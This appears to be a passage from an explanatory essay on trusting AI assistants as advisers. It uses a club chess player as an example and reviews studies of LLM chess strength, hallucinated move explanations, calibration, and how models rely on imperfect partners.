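The language models behind these assistants learn largely from text, and older ones often lost track of the pieces. The best now play better than most club players. chessbenchllm's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, which includes models released up to November 2026, puts Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 2243 on Lichess's scale for slow games, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 1996 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 1867. The site converts these to about 2130, 1760 and 1650 on the FIDE scale. By the Elo formula, Gemini would be expected to score 0.97 against a club player rated 1500 and 0.02 against Carlsen. These estimates are rough,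 since Gemini's rating comes from only 13 games and could plausibly be 200 points higher or lower.

Progress in general ability is a poor guide to how well a model plays chess. On the same list, an OpenAI model from September 2023 is rated 1643, while GPT-5.5, from April 2026, doesn't get above 523 at any setting. GPT-6 Astra came out only five months after GPT-5.5.

These models also sometimes attempt illegal moves, which an engine can't do because it chooses from a list of legal ones. GPT-6 Astra's first attempt at a move is legal 99.5% of the time, and Claude Fable 5.2's 98.2% of the time. If such errors were independent, GPT-6 Astra would attempt at least one illegal move in 18% of 40-move games, and Claude Fable 5.2 in 52%. *Game Arena* (2026), which tested ten models available in February 2026, found that all ten favoured the same opening, the Sicilian Defence, that errors were concentrated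 in the later stages of games, and that the weaker models attempted more illegal moves as a game went on. A player who tries out an assistant on a few familiar opening moves may therefore overrate it.

### The engine's move and the assistant's reasons

A model that finds a good move may still explain it badly. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) describes Queen, a model built by connecting Leela's network to a small language model. The researchers improved Queen over seven rounds. In each round, Queen explained the positions that would follow its three most promising moves, and another language model merged these into one explanation of the original position. The researchers then trained Queen on the merged explanations that passed a check against Stockfish. Queen's rating rose from 1782 to 2697, close to the median grandmaster's 2730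 on Lichess.

The researchers compared Queen with four other models. The table gives results for 1,000 positions from human games. A mistake is a move that lowers the expected win rate by at least 10%. The last two columns show the scores, from 1 to 5, that GPT-5.6 Sol gave the written explanations, including its own.

| Model | Rating | First move not a mistake | Whole line free of mistakes | Use of chess ideas | Fluency |
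|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 2697 | 97.1% | 66.6% | 2.76 | 4.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 | 89.0% | 63.0% | 3.30 | 4.98 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 | 86.8% | 61.5% | 3.61 | 4.99 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1822 | 73.6% | 47.1% | 2.94 | 4.96 |
| C1-4B | lost all 32 games | 38.8% | not tested | 2.16 | 4.94 |

C1-4B, a small model trained to explain chess, lost every game but wrote almost as fluently as the best. Queen chose the best moves, yet it used chess ideas less well than GPT-5.6 Luna, which is rated nearly 900 points lower. Bhaskar and colleagues think that when Queen invents a threat or a pattern, the merging step can carry it into the next round of training. The ratings depend on the test. chessbenchllm rates GPT-5.6 Sol at only 1587 at the same effort setting, though the two sources nearly agree on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

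The club player uses two programs. The engine chooses the pawn push and passes its evaluation and main line to the assistant, which writes the reasons. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) points out that an engine's evaluation shows which move it rates highest but not the chess ideas behind the choice. The assistant has to work out those ideas, so it can give a false reason for a good move, or a true observation that doesn't explain why the move is good.

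Hebbar, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucinations on the Board*, measured how often this goes wrong. They asked models to explain 325 moves to a club-level player, with and without access to Stockfish and to tools that report facts such as which squares a piece attacks. They then split each explanation into claims and each claim into details, and had GPT-5.4 check the details with similar tools. In one example, a model wrote that a queen move centralised the queen, attacked a bishop and prepared to enter along an open file. The move did centralise the queen, but the queen didn't attack the bishop, and a pawn blocked the file.

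| Model | False details, alone | With tools | Detection of bad moves, alone | With tools | Expert ideas covered, alone | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 9.2% | 12.5 | 97.6 | 44.6% | 44.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% | 13.4% | 22.2 | 93.0 | 45.3% | 58.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.0% | 6.7% | 25.4 | 64.7 | 58.2% | 48.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.7% | 14.6% | 23.9 | 83.9 | 30.1% | 53.2% |

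The score for detecting bad moves is 100 if a model criticises every bad move and no good one, and 0 if it catches no bad moves. Gemini's results with tools are low partly because it ran out of tool calls and wrote nothing for about 30% of the positions. All four models date from the first half of 2026, so newer ones may do better.

With an engine, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 judged moves almost perfectly because they could repeat the engine's verdict, but their explanations improved much less. Hebbar and colleagues count a claim as correct only if every detail in it holds, and only 59% of GPT-5.4's claims met this standard even with the engine. If an explanation made five such claims with independent errors, all five would be correct only 7% of the time.

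The true error rates may be higher. Each of four experienced players agreed with at least 83% of GPT-5.4's rejections of claims but only 14 to 57% of its acceptances, though there were just 15 of those. The error rates also leave out purely strategic claims, such as that a move improves piece coordination, because no tool can check them. A club player can see from the board whether a queen attacks a bishop, but she can't easily check the strategic claims either.

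The quality of the writing doesn't help her tell good explanations from bad ones. In an earlier evaluation method, a language model grades each explanation as a whole, using the engine's analysis as a reference. It gave high marks for relevance to 96.9% of all the explanations GPT-5.4 wrote without tools, and to the same share of those in which at least half the details were false.

She should therefore trust the verdict on the push about as much as she trusts the engine, and treat each reason as a separate claim. She also inherits the engine's errors. If the engine rates a drawn fortress at +3.00, an assistant that repeats its verdict will probably also explain why White is winning.

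She can get more useful reasons by asking what the push achieves that the rook exchange doesn't. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* frames explanations this way and tests whether their ideas also hold in lines of play that the explanations weren't based on. For example, if the assistant says that the push keeps a knight off a key square, she can check a few other lines after each move to see whether the knight gets there only after the exchange.

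It is unclear whether such explanations would improve her chess. Of the 84 groups of studies that Ciancarini and Pareschi mapped, nine dealt with explanation, six tested whether explanations were correct or useful, and five tested whether they reflected the reasoning behind the move. None of the studies of language models measured whether a person and a model did better together than either did alone.

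### Uneven ability

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model solves 98% of the problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. The same model plays chess like a decent club player. Someone who had seen it do only one of these would probably misjudge how well it does the other.

The best assistant for one subject may not be the best for another. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports scores from the research organisation Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

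Tasks without a checkable answer seem to be harder for these models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch's standard for employees, not even the two that lead its index. This isn't an error rate, and the models may have lacked background that an employee would have. But Kahneman and Klein's conditions would lead us to expect such a gap. A program can mark a chess move or many mathematical answers, so a model can get rapid, clear feedback on millions of attempts. Feedback on career advice takes years, and even then nobody knows how the other choice would have turned out.

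The rule for disagreements also stops working here, because it needs the probability that the adviser is right. The club player has no record of past cases from which to estimate how often an assistant is right about whether someone should become a chess teacher. She can still divide the question into parts and check some of them, such as what chess teachers in her area charge and how many pupils she would need to replace her salary. The assistant may help with both, and she can verify its answers. She is a better judge than the assistant of how much she would enjoy the work.

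### Whether a model can tell when it doesn't know

Uneven ability would matter less if an assistant's confidence rose and fell with its accuracy. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, measures something close to this with factual questions that a model may decline to answer. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model didn't get right. The rate was 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra, and Astra was no less accurate.

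In an invented example, two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. On the other 40, the first gives 37 wrong answers and declines to answer 3, so 62% of its answers are right. The second gives 20 wrong answers and declines to answer 20, so 75% of its answers are right. The second is clearly a better adviser, although it can't answer any more questions correctly than the first and still gives wrong answers to half of the remaining 40.

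This test measures only whether a model declines, not whether its stated probabilities are accurate. A user can check those on a small scale. The club player could ask the assistant for a probability with each checkable claim about a position, then look at 20 claims that it rated at 90%. About 18 should be true. If only 13 are, she has good evidence that it is overconfident, because a well-calibrated assistant would do that badly only about once in 400 tries. She would have to repeat the check for other subjects, since good calibration on chess doesn't guarantee good calibration on tax or health.

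### Language models as users of advice

Much like the club player, an assistant that consults an engine has to decide how far to rely on it. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tested how well seven language models make such decisions. In each of 324 scenarios, a model worked with partners who sometimes failed, and made three decisions in a row, such as whether to delegate a task, pay for a check, help a partner improve or use a backup. The instructions stated how likely the partners were to fail and what everything cost, so the best choice could be calculated exactly.

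In 15 of the scenarios, the best first choice had a slightly worse immediate result but revealed something useful about a partner. The last column shows how many times each model made that choice.

| Model | All three decisions right | Chose to learn about the partner |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 15 of 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 12 of 15 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 9 of 15 |
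| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | 12 of 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 1 of 15 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 0 of 15 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 3 of 15 |

In one of these scenarios, a model could reserve the routes that two advisers recommended, at an expected cost of 1.837, or follow one adviser, at 1.860. Reserving both saves a little now, but the model learns only that at least one route worked. If it follows one adviser, it learns whether that adviser was right, which helps with later decisions and lowers the expected cost over all three rounds from 9.28 to 8.68. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 each reserved both routes.

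The models also paid for checks that they didn't need. The value of a check is

expected cost of deciding without it − expected cost of deciding with its result

and the check is worth buying only if this is more than the fee. If no possible result would change the decision, the value is zero. In 32 scenarios the best choice was not to check, but Claude Sonnet 5 paid for a check in 29 of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. In one case, the check cost 0.30 and lowered later costs by only 0.046, and every model except GPT-5.6 Sol bought it.

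Most of these mistakes were minor. On average, the models lost between 0.2% and 8% of the difference between the best and worst choices. The experiment also separates trust from reliance by showing that a model can have exact information about a partner's reliability and still rely on that partner too much or too little. In 24 of the scenarios, Chu and Huang told the models the exact probabilities that followed from the evidence so far. Claude Haiku 4.5 then corrected six of its eight errors but made five new ones.

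These scenarios leave out the club player's hardest task, estimating how reliable the adviser is. An assistant that does well when the instructions state the failure rates may do worse with a real engine, whose failure rate in fortresses it would have to estimate.

### What an adviser should say about its limits

Developers publish documents that set out how their models should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026) proposes a passage about giving advice that such documents could include. It was written in April 2026 after a couple of days' work and calls its conclusions "very tentative".

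The draft describes the model as an adviser, not a decision-maker. The model should ask questions when it lacks context, suggest options the user has overlooked, and say so when a decision seems too important to make quickly or alone. It should disagree openly but still help if the user decides otherwise, unless helping would cause serious harm. If it raises a point the user didn't ask about, it should make that clear.

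The author compared answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with the advice a good adviser would give in four invented situations. The assistants often began a detailed analysis before they knew enough to make it helpful. In one situation, similar to the club player's question about her job, a product manager feels an itch to do something else and asks for options. The author wanted the assistant to find out why. In the author's example of a good answer, the reasons turn out to be monotony and a wish for more meaningful work, which starting a company might not fix.

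The draft has a rule that the model should question how the user is making the decision, but no rule that it should say how reliable its own advice is on the subject. There is a good case for adding one. The assistant may be the only party able to report how it produced an answer, including whether it ran an engine, looked something up or relied on its training, and the user can't tell from the prose. The risk of dependence is another reason to add the rule. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people lose little when a calculator replaces their mental arithmetic, because the skill is narrow and calculators are reliable. Depending on an assistant could weaken much broader skills, such as critical thinking, which people need to judge its advice.

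The main objection is that people stop noticing constant warnings, as they seem to have done with Okamura and Yamada's permanent reliability display. Forethought has a similar worry about an assistant that keeps questioning the user's approach, and suggests that the assistant question it mainly when the stakes are high.

A warning on every answer also doesn't help users pick out the wrong ones, even if they read it. Suppose 10 of an assistant's 100 answers are wrong. If it warns about all 100, an answer with a warning is still 10% likely to be wrong. If it warns about only 15, and these include 7 of the wrong ones, an answer with a warning is 47% likely to be wrong, and an answer without one is 3.5% likely to be wrong. A user with time to check 15 answers would find 7 errors by checking the ones with warnings, but only one or two by choosing at random.

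This works only if the assistant can tell which of its answers are likely to be wrong, and the hallucination rates suggest that today's models can only partly do this. But the assistant can easily state some limits. It can tell the club player which of its statements come from the engine, which it has checked on the board, and which are its own reading of the position. When she asks about her job, it can say that it doesn't know how much she has saved or whether she has ever taught, and ask her about both.
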